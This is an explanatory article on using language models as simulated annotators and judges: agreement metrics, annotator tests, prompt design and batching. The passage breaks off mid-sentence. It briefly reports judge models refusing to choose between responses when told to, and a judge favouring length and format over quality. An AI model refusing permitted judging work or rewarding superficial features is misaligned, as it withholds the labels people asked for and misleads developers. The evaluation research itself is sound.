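# Simulated annotators: testing judging prompts, randomising pair order, and removing spurious correlations from model-made preference labels

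## Language models as stand-ins for human annotators

A simulated annotator is a language model that takes the place of a human in reading an instruction and two responses to it, and reporting which response is better. Developers of chat models need thousands of these comparisons to rank their models and train new ones. Human annotators are slow and expensive. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluator from 2023, 1,000 human labels take about ten hours and cost 300 dollars, while its GPT-4 annotator produces the same number in 24 minutes for less than 14 dollars. A simulated annotator used to evaluate models is usually called a judge.

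The saving is worthwhile only if the model's choices can replace human annotators' choices. They often can, at least approximately, but the model makes several distinct kinds of error, and correcting one may not correct the others.

### One pair and one label

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) gave their human annotators a worked example. The instruction is to paraphrase the question "What is the capital of France?" Response A is "The capital of France is Paris." Response B is a request for "the name of the city that serves as the capital of France". B is better because it rewords the question instead of answering it, so the preference label for this pair is "B".

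A label of this kind doesn't record how much better B is, or why. The human annotators could choose "slightly better", and did so for around 18% of pairs, but the researchers treated those choices as ordinary labels in training. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a paper on language bias in judges, lists two alternatives to comparing pairs: pointwise judging, where the model grades a single response, and listwise judging, where it ranks several. The paper itself deals with pairs, as does most of what follows.

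Getting a label from a language model requires a judging prompt, which specifies what to compare, by what standard, and in what form to answer. For the France pair, it would contain the instruction, the two responses, a line or two on what counts as better, and a request to reply with one letter. The standard is the hardest part to write, because a prompt meant to imitate human annotators has to condense their criteria into instructions a model will follow. The guideline for AlpacaFarm's annotators listed helpfulness, natural language, factual accuracy and the annotator's own aesthetic taste, but left the final decision to their own judgement.

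AlpacaEval's program shuffles the order of the two responses, inserts them into a template, runs GPT-4 at temperature 0 (the setting at which the model always picks the most probable next word), and extracts the preference from the reply. The annotator is the combination of model, prompt and sampling settings, so changing the model while keeping the prompt produces a new annotator, which may behave differently from the old one.

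Two careful readers may disagree about a pair, so researchers often collect several labels and take the most common one, called the human majority label. AlpacaEval has four human labels for each of about 650 pairs. If three of the four readers choose B for the France pair, the majority label is B. If they split two against two, AlpacaEval picks one at random.

How much readers disagree depends on the task, and they can disagree a lot. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which used a judge to rate the quality of arguments, checked that judge against 288 paid participants. Pairs of participants agreed on only 56.0% of comparisons, where chance would give about 50%. The judge matched the human majority on 72.0%. The 16-point gap does not measure how much better the judge was than the people, because a majority vote averages away some of the noise in individual votes and is therefore easier to match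 than one other person's vote.

### What the labels are for

The simpler use of a judge is to rank models on a leaderboard. A developer runs a new model on a fixed set of instructions, pairs each response with one from a reference model, and has the judge label every pair. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the judge prefers the new model's response. The France pair counts as 1 if B came from the new model and 0 if A did. AlpacaEval counts a pair of identical responses as 0.5.

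On the 805 instructions of AlpacaFarm's evaluation set, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 805). This covers only the variation from which instructions are in the set, and the choice of annotator can change the win rate much more. Dubois and colleagues had both people and simulated annotators compare several models with Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. ChatGPT won 52.9% of comparisons according to people and 61.4% according to the simulated annotators. A small model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers won 44.3% according to people and 36.7% according to the simulated annotators. ChatGPT's lead over the small model was therefore about 9 points with people and 25 with simulated annotators.

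The second use is training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy for what people want from a response, which nobody can write down as a precise formula. The book's pipeline has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels comparing responses and use them to train a reward model, which takes an instruction and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they optimise the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

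Simulated annotators can supply the labels for the second step. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes UltraFeedback Binarized, a dataset of about 61,000 training pairs whose labels all come from GPT-4. GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one.

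Bad labels do more harm in training than in evaluation. On a leaderboard, a judge that favours long answers gives some extra points to models that happen to write them. Training on that judge's labels pushes a model to write longer answers. The simplest way of optimising against a reward model is best-of-16 sampling, where the language model writes sixteen responses and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. In AlpacaFarm, this raised the average response length from 278 to 570 characters. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the original model named them in one sentence, while the trained model wrote a list with an explanation for each.

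Some of that is surely an improvement, because human annotators preferred the trained model, and its win rate rose from 44% to 55%. But Stanford CRFM's *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the announcement accompanying the paper, says the team did not know how much of the gain came from style and how much from factuality or correctness.

### From labels to scores

Turning a set of A and B labels into a score requires some mathematics, and the same mathematics is also the natural way to describe bias.

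Suppose an annotator labels the France pair many times and chooses B with probability p. The odds of B are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The logistic function turns log-odds t back into a probability:

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Log-odds of 0 give a probability of 0.50, log-odds of 1 give 0.73, and log-odds of 2 give 0.88. Negative values mirror these around 0.50, so −1 gives 0.27. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the probability, and raising them from 1 to 2 adds 15. Each further unit adds less, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

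The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every item a score and assumes that the log-odds of one item beating another equal the difference between their scores. With score a for response A and score b for response B:

P(B beats A) = σ(b − a) = e^b / (e^a + e^b)

If B's score is 2 points higher than A's, annotators should choose B 88% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change this percentage.

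In practice the labels are known and the scores are not, so developers look for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Dubois and colleagues trained their reward models this way. Each label adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability of that label under the current scores. If B's score is 2 higher than A's, the penalty is 0.13 for the label "B" and 2.13 for the label "A", so a single wrong label can shift the scores quite a lot. If wrong labels are in the minority and fall at random, they push the scores closer together without reversing their order. If they fall mostly on pairs where the worse response is longer, the best fit is a reward model that rewards length.

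A bias can be measured on the same log-odds scale. Suppose some feature of response A that has nothing to do with paraphrasing adds 1 to the log-odds in A's favour. In the France pair, B's lead drops from 2 to 1 and its probability of winning from 0.88 to 0.73, so B still wins most of the time. If two responses are equally good and only one has the feature, the other's probability of winning falls from 0.50 to 0.27. A bias of fixed size therefore changes the probability most on close pairs, which is a problem when comparing two models of similar strength, because they will produce many close pairs.

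*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes the output of such models as latent preference or quality scores, but preference and quality can differ. The fitting procedure recovers whatever the annotators responded to, and it cannot distinguish quality from a shared preference for bullet points. A single score also cannot represent every pattern of preference. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that preferences on complex questions can be intransitive (A over B, B over C, C over A), and no three numbers can reproduce that. It also notes that people's preferences have several dimensions, which a reward model reduces to one.

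### The problem as AlpacaFarm posed it

AlpacaFarm came out in May 2023, when academic researchers could rarely experiment with learning from human feedback because they could not afford to collect it. Dubois and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, proposed running the experiments in simulation and using real people only once a method looked promising.

The simulated labels had to be cheap, agree with people's choices and reflect people's tastes. They also had to vary as human labels do, because real annotators contradict each other and themselves, and a training method that works on consistent labels may fail on inconsistent ones. A pool of 13 simulated annotators, with some noise added deliberately, provided this variation. Their tastes were fairly close to people's. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%, while for responses that contained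 lists the figures were 69% and 63%.

A model used to simulate human annotators should share their bias towards long answers, but the same bias is a defect when the goal is to find out which model gives more accurate answers. Much of the later argument about bias in judges depends on which of these two purposes the judge serves.

To test whether the whole system ranked methods correctly, the researchers trained models on simulated labels and evaluated them with simulated annotators, then repeated the process with human labels and human evaluators and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.98 across eleven systems, including some existing models that they only evaluated. This strongly supports using the simulator to choose between methods. It is much weaker evidence that any individual label is correct, since errors on single pairs can average out over 805 instructions.

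Those instructions came from five public collections. They include a request for handwriting help and a question about the causes of the Great Depression, so they resemble everyday chatbot use more than expert work. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, paid a median of $21 an hour, provided the human labels. The researchers gave 34 candidates a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed more than 70% of the time with labels made by five of the authors. They later dropped one worker whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time, which was unusually low among the annotators. The human preferences in AlpacaFarm therefore come from a small group selected partly for agreeing with the authors and, in one case, with a language model.

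The human labels cost about 300 dollars per 1,000. AlpacaFarm's text gives three different figures for the saving, and two of them are easy to trace:

| Labels | Cost per 1,000 | Saving against people |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 300 dollars | – |
| Simulated annotators for evaluation | 12 dollars | 25 times |
| Simulated annotators for training | 6 dollars | 50 times |

The training labels cost half as much because the researchers added noise by assigning half of them by coin toss, which needs no call to a language model. The abstract gives no dollar amount with its figure of 45 times, so 25 times is the better figure to quote for labels that a model produced.

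### Three faults to keep apart

The most obvious fault a judge can have is disagreeing with people. If most readers choose B for the France pair and the judge consistently chooses A, the judge is wrong by the human standard, and asking it again will not help. Evidence that one judge agrees with people does not show that another does. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) makes this point about the early studies of judges, which tested capable models and do not establish that small models running on a local machine are as reliable.

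A judge can also be inconsistent. It may choose B on six runs out of ten and A on the other four, or change its answer when the two responses trade places. Averaging over repeated runs helps with this, but not when a judge consistently disagrees with human annotators. Consistent disagreement is also easier to miss, because a judge that always gives the same answer looks dependable. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, cites an experiment in which two small local judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

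The remaining fault is that a judge responds to something other than quality, which a correct label can hide. In the France pair, the better response, B, is also the longer one, with 16 words against 6. A judge that understood the instruction would choose B, but so would a judge that counted words. Telling the two judges apart requires pairs in which the longer response is worse, or some other way of separating length from quality.

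Testing a judge for bias also requires a comparison with people, since a feature that sways the judge may be one that readers rightly value. *Judging the Judges* (2026) made this comparison for markdown, the simple markup for headings, bold type and bullet points. Two human annotators judged 30 pairs and chose the markdown side in 57% of their verdicts. Four of the five model judges chose it more often, by 17 to 40 percentage points. With so few pairs, the smallest margin amounts to about five labels and could be due to chance, though the largest is hard to explain that way. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was within 3 points of the human rate, so on this sample its preference for markdown may be no stronger than that of readers.

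## Testing a judging prompt against human labels

A developer tests a judging prompt by collecting human labels on a sample of pairs, running the judge on the same pairs and counting how often the two match. Stanford CRFM did this for AlpacaFarm in 2023, where a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (65% against 66%). AlpacaEval then added a routine that scores any new prompt against the same 648 pairs, each with four human labels. Those 2,592 labels cost about $780, but developers can reuse them for every prompt. Running the best GPT-4 prompt four times on every pair costs about $35.

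### Agreement, majority error and variance

Agreement is the share of pairs on which a label matches the majority of human labels. When the label comes from a human annotator, the majority excludes it, because annotators would otherwise be partly agreeing with themselves. The program sets aside each of the four human labels in turn and checks whether it matches the majority of the other three.

Suppose the four readers of the France pair chose B, B, B and A. If we set aside any one B, the remaining labels are two Bs and an A, so the label matches the majority. If we set aside the A, the remaining labels are all Bs, so it doesn't match. Agreement on this pair is therefore 3 out of 4. On a pair that splits two against two, agreement is zero, because removing a label always leaves the other side in the majority. If annotators labelled every pair by coin toss, the higher scores from lopsided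 pairs would offset these zeros, and overall agreement would be exactly 50% on average.

The program scores a judge in the same way, by comparing its label with the majority of three human labels. It also runs the judge four times on each pair, varying the order of the responses and any random sampling, to compute two more figures. Majority error is the share of pairs on which the judge's most common label differs from the most common human label. Variance is how often one of the judge's labels differs from the majority of its other three. AlpacaEval's documentation describes both as agreements, but the published figures are error rates. For example, a rule that always picks the longer response gives the same label on every run, and its variance in the table is 0.

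The figures are percentages except in the last column, which gives the rank correlation between two leaderboards of nine models, one built from the annotator's labels and the other from human labels. The developers used the standard prompt, with small changes, for several models.

| Annotator | Agreement | Majority error | Variance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best prompt | 69.2 | 28.4 | 14.6 | 0.97 |
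| Llama 3 70B | 67.5 | 32.3 | 8.2 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4, standard prompt | 66.9 | 31.5 | 14.6 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm prompt | 66.4 | 30.2 | 19.3 | 0.85 |
| Human annotators | 65.7 | 0 | 34.3 | 1.00 |
| Claude, standard prompt | 65.3 | 32.4 | 18.5 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, LMSYS prompt | 65.3 | 31.6 | 15.9 | 0.98 |
| Davinci003, standard prompt | 64.1 | 33.8 | 22.7 | 0.85 |
| Always the longer response | 62.2 | 37.8 | 0 | 0.27 |
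| ChatGPT, standard prompt | 57.3 | 39.4 | 34.1 | 0.72 |

A human annotator scores 3.5 points below the best GPT-4 prompt on agreement with human labels, and only 3.5 points above a rule that always picks the longer response. An agreement figure in the sixties is therefore weak evidence that a judge understands the responses, and 50% is too low a baseline for comparison. The rule does much worse at ranking models, with a correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 prompt. The developers warn that correlations over nine models are unreliable, but this difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

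### Why a judge can outscore a person

A model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, mostly because it can choose the more popular response consistently. Suppose that on some pair each annotator independently chooses B with probability 0.7. The majority of three annotators is then B with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. One more annotator matches that majority with probability 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216, or about 61%. A judge that always chooses B matches it 78% of the time, 17 points more than the annotator. The judge could pick the less popular response on 30% of such pairs and still match the majority as often as a person does.

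The same arithmetic limits how high any judge can score. If all 648 pairs were equally contentious, human agreement of 65.7% would mean that annotators choose the more popular response about 74% of the time, and a perfect judge would match the majority of three on 83% of pairs. If annotators were instead unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, a perfect judge would score 65.7%, no better than a person. The highest possible score is somewhere in between, so 69.2% may be much closer to it than it looks. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *AltRA-Test* that nobody can tell whether a given accuracy is good or poor without knowing the highest possible score.

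A majority label also hides the reason for a disagreement. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng et al., 2026) proves that a forced choice between A and B cannot reveal how many annotators saw a tie. If 60% of annotators choose A, it may be that 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, or that 20% prefer A and the other 80% see no difference and pick at random. A judge that chooses B is wrong by the majority label in both cases, but in the second case, most readers wouldn't mind.

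### How the two errors combine

Write b for majority error and v for variance. With only two possible labels, a single label from the judge can match the human majority in two ways. Either the judge's usual label is right and this label follows it, or the usual label is wrong and this label departs from it. If the two errors were independent, agreement would be:

(1 − b)(1 − v) + bv

For the best GPT-4 prompt, the formula gives 0.716 × 0.854 + 0.284 × 0.146 = 65.3%, but the figure in the table is 69.2%. The formula is too low for every language model in the table, by 2.7 to 5.3 points. It is exact only for the human annotators, whose majority error is zero by definition, and for the longer-response rule, which never varies.

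The formula falls short because the two errors tend to occur together. A judge wavers most on close pairs, where its majority is also most likely to be wrong. Four runs are also a small sample, so the majority is sometimes a fluke that another run will usually correct. For this reason, the documentation warns that the published majority errors are probably too high. In both situations, the label departs from the majority where departing helps. The full formula accounts for this by adding twice the covariance of the two errors. For GPT-4, the missing 3.9 points imply that a label departs from the judge's majority on about 21% of pairs where that majority is wrong, but on only 12% where it is right.

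If the runs were independent, running GPT-4 several times and taking a vote would raise its agreement from 65.3% to 71.6%. Agreement actually starts at 69.2%, so voting adds 2.4 points for four times the cost.

### Comparing prompts and choosing the best

With 650 pairs and agreement near 69%, the standard error is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 650), or about 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval is about ±3.6 points. The four GPT-4 prompts in the table range from 65.3% to 69.2% agreement, and the middle two are half a point apart. Taken alone, these scores are weak evidence of which wording is better.

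Running both prompts on the same pairs helps, because pairs they label identically cannot favour either prompt. Suppose prompts P and Q give different labels on 80 of 650 pairs. P matches the human majority on 50 of those, and Q matches it on the other 30, so P's agreement is 20 pairs, or 3.1 points, higher. A developer who treated the scores as coming from separate samples would calculate a standard error of 2.6 points for that difference and dismiss it as noise. McNemar's test uses only the 80 pairs where the labels differ. If P and Q were equally good, each should match the majority on about 40 of them, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 only about 3% of the time.

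Trying many prompts and keeping the one with the highest score also tends to overstate that prompt's agreement with the human labels. If ten prompts each have a true agreement of 66%, their measured scores will scatter around that value. The highest of ten independent scores lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, which here is nearly 3 points. Prompts tested on the same pairs share some of their sampling error, so the inflation is smaller. It is about 1.5 points if any two of the ten differ on about 80 pairs, as P and Q do. That is still enough to make an average prompt look like an improvement.

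Choosing the prompt on one part of the labelled pairs and measuring its agreement on the rest avoids inflating the winning prompt's score. The estimate is less precise, with the standard error rising to 2.6 points on 325 pairs. AlpacaEval selected its recommended annotators using the same human labels that gave the published scores, so 69.2% is probably a little high. It also advises users to validate a judge on their own instructions with their own human labels, which would remove the inflation and test the judge on the task they need it for.

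### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is hard to compare between tasks, because some tasks make it easy to agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement two annotators would reach if each kept their usual proportion of A and B labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when agreement is below chance.

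If the program shuffles the responses so that A and B each win about half the time, P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 2P_o − 1. GPT-4's 69.2% agreement gives a kappa of 0.38, and the longer-response rule's 62.2% gives 0.24. Both count as "fair" agreement on the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and many papers still use, so the label is too coarse to separate them.

Correcting for chance makes more difference when one label is common. If a judge and a person each mark 90% of responses in a safety task as safe, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of responses, by chance alone. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. That is much lower than any kappa for GPT-4 in the table, even though 85% is higher than any of GPT-4's raw agreement rates there.

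Researchers who work with numerical ratings often report correlation instead, which can miss a systematic difference between the judge's scores and people's. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores 0.3 points lower than people, which could have a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings but a kappa of only 0.45. Such a judge would rank responses almost correctly but mislead most developers about how many were acceptable.

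### The alternative annotator test

Kappa has no built-in threshold for deciding whether a judge can replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the judge with the annotators themselves. The judge may replace them if it represents the group about as well as a typical member does.

The test needs at least three annotators. It sets one aside and checks, for each pair, whether the judge or that annotator agrees more with the others. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 chose B for the France pair, annotator 3 chose A, and the judge chose B. With annotator 3 set aside, the judge matches both remaining labels and annotator 3 matches neither, so the judge wins the pair. With annotator 1 set aside, the remaining labels are B and A. The judge and annotator 1 each match one, and the tie counts in favour of both.

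Two proportions summarise the results for each annotator. One, ρ_f, is the share of pairs on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator. The other, ρ_h, is the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the annotator if a paired t-test shows that

ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and his co-authors set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Testing several annotators creates several chances of a false win, so they apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which keeps the expected share of false wins at 5% or less. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

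The choice of ε can decide the outcome. A judge that does worse than an annotator on 25% of pairs, better on 15%, and equally well on 60% has a ρ_f of 0.75 and a ρ_h of 0.85. With ε at 0.2 and 200 pairs, the judge beats this annotator (t is about −2.3), even though it loses more often than it wins. With ε at 0.1, it fails, and more data would not help because the gap between ρ_h and ρ_f equals ε. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price, not that it is as good as a person.

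Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for categorical labels, the best judge is one that always outputs the majority vote. It does at least as well as every annotator on every item, which fits the arithmetic above, where the steady judge beat the individual annotator. The method is limited, however, because a judge can score perfectly while ignoring every minority view. Calderon and colleagues propose a variant for subjective tasks where those views matter.

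They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which three experts compared pairs of conversations with chatbots. This is the dataset most like the pairwise judging described so far. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of its items but did not beat any of the experts. With about 82 items per expert, the test may have had too little data to detect a good judge, although drawing larger samples from the dataset did not produce a pass at the stricter ε of 0.1. The paper recommends 50 to 100 labelled items for most tasks.

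The test has to follow each annotator across many items, which crowdsourced data often don't allow. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet this requirement, and their version works without knowing who gave which label. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares agreement within the two panels. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two annotators. With R_h for the alpha of the all-human panel and R_m for that of the mixed panel, the judge passes if

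R_m + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) > R_h

holds in at least 95% of repeated random draws. The margin lets the judge increase disagreement by up to a tenth.

In MultiPref, a collection of human preferences, alpha among people is 0.28. The margin is therefore about 0.07, and the mixed panel has to stay above roughly 0.21, with some room for sampling error. Alpha rose to 0.33 when Gemini-3.1 Pro took one annotator's place, but fell to 0.12, well below the threshold, when the small Llama-3.1-8B did.

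One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, contains images whose correct labels are known, so it can be used to check whether the test accepts the right judges. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence for the procedure, though a choice between two replies, unlike an image label, may have no right answer.

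### How far judges match people, task by task

The largest recent comparison is also from Omar and colleagues, who tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). The number rose to 95 (47%) when a combination counted as a pass if any of up to five prompting methods succeeded. Some of that increase must be the selection effect described earlier, because the researchers picked the winning method on the same items used for the test. The best single method, a vote over several prompts, passed in 83 combinations.

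The task mattered more than the prompt. Every judge passed the test on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed when rating persuasiveness or loneliness. People agreed closely on loneliness (alpha 0.90), and the best judge lowered that to 0.61, so the low scores there can't be due to a vague task. Gemini-3.1 Pro was the best individual model, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

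Preference data pose the opposite problem, because people hardly agree with each other. For preferences between generated images, videos or speech samples, alpha among people ranged from 0.01 to 0.12. The test allows a margin proportional to disagreement, which becomes so wide at that level that, in simulations, even a judge answering at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1. The paper recommends using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. MultiPref's alpha is slightly above that threshold.

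Earlier models varied just as widely. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human judgements, most of them categories or ratings. GPT-4o had the highest average kappa of the 11 models on categorical tasks, tied with Llama-3.1-70B, at 0.28, but an average hides most of what happened:

| Task | GPT-4o's kappa with people |
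|---|---|
| Following an instruction, ordinary cases | 0.84 |
| Following an instruction, with a misleadingly attractive wrong answer | 0.58 |
| Safety of medical responses | 0.01 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES, 990 items) | −0.24 |

Some of the weakness on safety came from models refusing to answer. The researchers replaced invalid replies with random labels, which pulls kappa towards zero. Random labels can't make kappa clearly negative, however, so GPT-4o must have disagreed with people systematically on the conversations. The gap between GPT-4o and people also varied between tasks that people found about equally hard. On one factual consistency dataset, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.72, compared with 0.74 between a single annotator and the group. On a dataset of dialogues, the figures were 0.05 and 0.58.

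Who provides the labels also matters. On graded tasks, all 11 models correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria, but call this speculative. If they are right, a developer who validates a judge with crowd workers will overestimate how well it would agree with specialists. For example, AlpacaEval's developers report that their crowd workers tended to favour style over factuality.

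Model judges do best when they have something to check an answer against. Han and colleagues had 54 models and three expert annotators per item compare 1,994 answers with a reference answer. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.80, and 27 of the models came close to it or slightly exceeded it. The paper calls four of these "super-consistent" judges, but they scored between 0.804 and 0.813, hardly above the experts' average, and the group disappears if the cut-off moves from 1 to 1.5 standard deviations. The standard deviation also comes from only three pairs of annotators, so the paper's categories are less reliable than its broader finding that half the models could check an answer against a reference about as well as an expert. That finding implies little about whether the models can choose between two open-ended replies without a reference.

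### Testing consistency without human labels

A judge can also be tested without human labels, which are expensive and vary a lot between people. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SAGE, a test that uses only the judge's own answers. The judge compares six responses to each of 650 questions, taking every pair in both orders, which makes 30 judgements per question. SAGE then finds the smallest number of judgements that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. It also counts how often a verdict changes when the two responses swap positions.

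A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made at least one mistake, whatever the true order is. The fewest changes that would remove all such contradictions is therefore a lower bound on the number of mistakes. A full run costs less than 7 dollars, compared with an estimated 82,000 dollars for collecting the same judgements from people.

There is also evidence that the measure tracks accuracy. Across 13 models, the number of judgements that needed changing correlated with the error rate on trusted labels at 0.79 for the harder part of LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark, and at 0.88 for RewardBench 2. For the most consistent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 1.1 judgements per question needed changing when the six responses came from models of varied strength, and 4.1 when a single model wrote them all.

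The corresponding figures for human annotators were 2.2 and 6.5, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that human labels are an unreliable standard. But the comparison is unfair to the people, because different annotators judged the two orders of each pair, while each model judged both. The human figures therefore include ordinary disagreement between individuals.

The larger objection is that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. A rule that always picks the longer response never contradicts itself, because lengths form a ranking, so it would get a perfect score from SAGE. Yet it disagrees with the human majority on 37.8% of AlpacaEval's pairs. A rule that always picks the shorter response would be equally consistent but wrong on about 62%. Among real judges, Llama 3 70B is a less extreme example. It has little more than half the variance of the best GPT-4 prompt (8.2% against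 14.6%) but a higher majority error (32.3% against 28.4%).

This objection stands despite the high correlations, because they come from general-purpose models, and the more capable of these tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A developer who tuned a judge for consistency could make it less accurate, for instance by teaching it to apply a simple rule about length or format. Its SAGE score would still improve, and only a comparison with human labels could reveal the drop in accuracy.

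## How wording and answer format change the labels

AlpacaEval's four GPT-4 prompts differed by up to 4 points in agreement. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone why one prompt did better than another, because judging prompts tend to differ in several ways at once. Each sets a standard of quality, may add a rubric or worked examples, presents one pair or several, and asks for the answer in a particular form. Any of these can change the labels, and so can rewording a prompt without changing what it asks.

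### The standard and the rubric

A prompt can state its standard in one line or spell out a whole procedure for applying it. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, compared a short prompt with the longer ones from three automatic leaderboards. The short prompt asks directly which response is better and adds a few rules about answer format and avoiding bias. The leaderboard prompts often include detailed instructions on how to plan the evaluation and lay out the result. With GPT-4o as the judge, these were the percentages of labels that matched the human ones, averaged over both orders of the responses:

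| Prompt | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 97.5 | 84.5 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 85.7 |
| ArenaHard | 94.5 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| WildBench | 95.5 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 73.7 | 82.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 94.0 | 70.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 | 81.1 |

The short prompt also had the highest average across 25 open models, at 66.2% compared with 59.4% to 64.8% for the others. It had an advantage on the first two datasets, because the researchers who built LLMBar also wrote the prompt. But it also scored highest on InstruSum, where the task is to summarise an article to a specific request. On MT-Bench, all three longer prompts scored 3 to 4 points higher than the short one, so a developer who tested only on that dataset would have chosen a different prompt. MT-Bench has only 200 pairs here, though, so each score has a standard error of almost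 3 points and the reversal may be partly due to chance.

A rubric goes further than a general standard by describing what each score means. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) compared a concise rubric with the longer guideline that the human annotators had used, by having models rate shopping chatbots' replies from 1 to 5. On toxicity, the guideline raised Krippendorff's alpha between Llama 3.1 8B and the human ratings from −0.54 to 0.64. Some of the disagreement under the concise rubric arose because Llama partly reversed the scale, although the rubric defined 5 as non-toxic. Reversing its ratings alone raised alpha to 0.39. On bias and personalisation, the other two qualities, the longer guideline helped some models and hurt others.

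The choice of scale can also skew the labels. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked ten models to rate the toxicity of sentences on four scales, then converted all ratings to a range of 1 to 7. Ratings on the scale from −3 to 3 were 0.31 points too high on average, probably because the models treated 0 as "neutral" instead of "halfway to very toxic". Longer prompts that explained the scores reduced the error.

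A choice between A and B has no midpoint to misread, so these results say more about ratings than about preference labels.

### Worked examples and batches

Worked examples show the judge some items with their correct labels. They can convey a standard that is hard to describe, and they also show what form the answer should take. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompts, which had the most examples, raised agreement with human ratings (alpha) from 0.910 to 0.941 on toxicity and made almost no difference on sentiment. Those prompts also contained more detailed instructions, so the examples may not have caused the improvement.

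Examples make every call longer and more expensive. Stanford CRFM reduced the cost in AlpacaFarm by giving GPT-4 up to five pairs per call. If the examples take 1,000 words and each pair takes 300, batching five pairs cuts the words per label from 1,300 to 500. The team numbered every instruction and response to keep the pairs distinct, and wrote some of the examples in the same batched format. During development, they found that batches of up to 20 fitted into the prompt without a significant loss of performance.

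Larger batches may make a model's answers less consistent. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through direct API calls and in batches of fifty through an agent harness (software that runs a model as an agent). They gave it each prompt twice to check whether its answers matched. When it chose between two chatbot responses, they matched 96.5% of the time with direct calls and 88.1% in the harness. When it rated how coherent a summary was, they matched 99.8% of the time with direct calls and 68.4% in the harness. The researchers could not set the temperature in the harness, so batching may not be the only cause.

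### Getting the model to choose

A judge may refuse to pick a winner. In AlpacaFarm, ChatGPT did this most, giving replies such as "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences" even when the prompt told it to choose. Stanford CRFM found two remedies.

One was token biasing, which changes the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) before choosing one. OpenAI's API lets developers add a constant to the scores of particular tokens. Adding c to a token's score multiplies its odds against any other token by e^c, so adding −3 to "Neither" cuts its odds to about a twentieth. The team lowered the scores of tokens such as "Neither" and "Both" and raised those of the answers they wanted. This worked well when the model gave only a verdict but could cause problems when it reasoned first, presumably because the lower scores also make ordinary sentences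 such as "Both responses are accurate" less likely.

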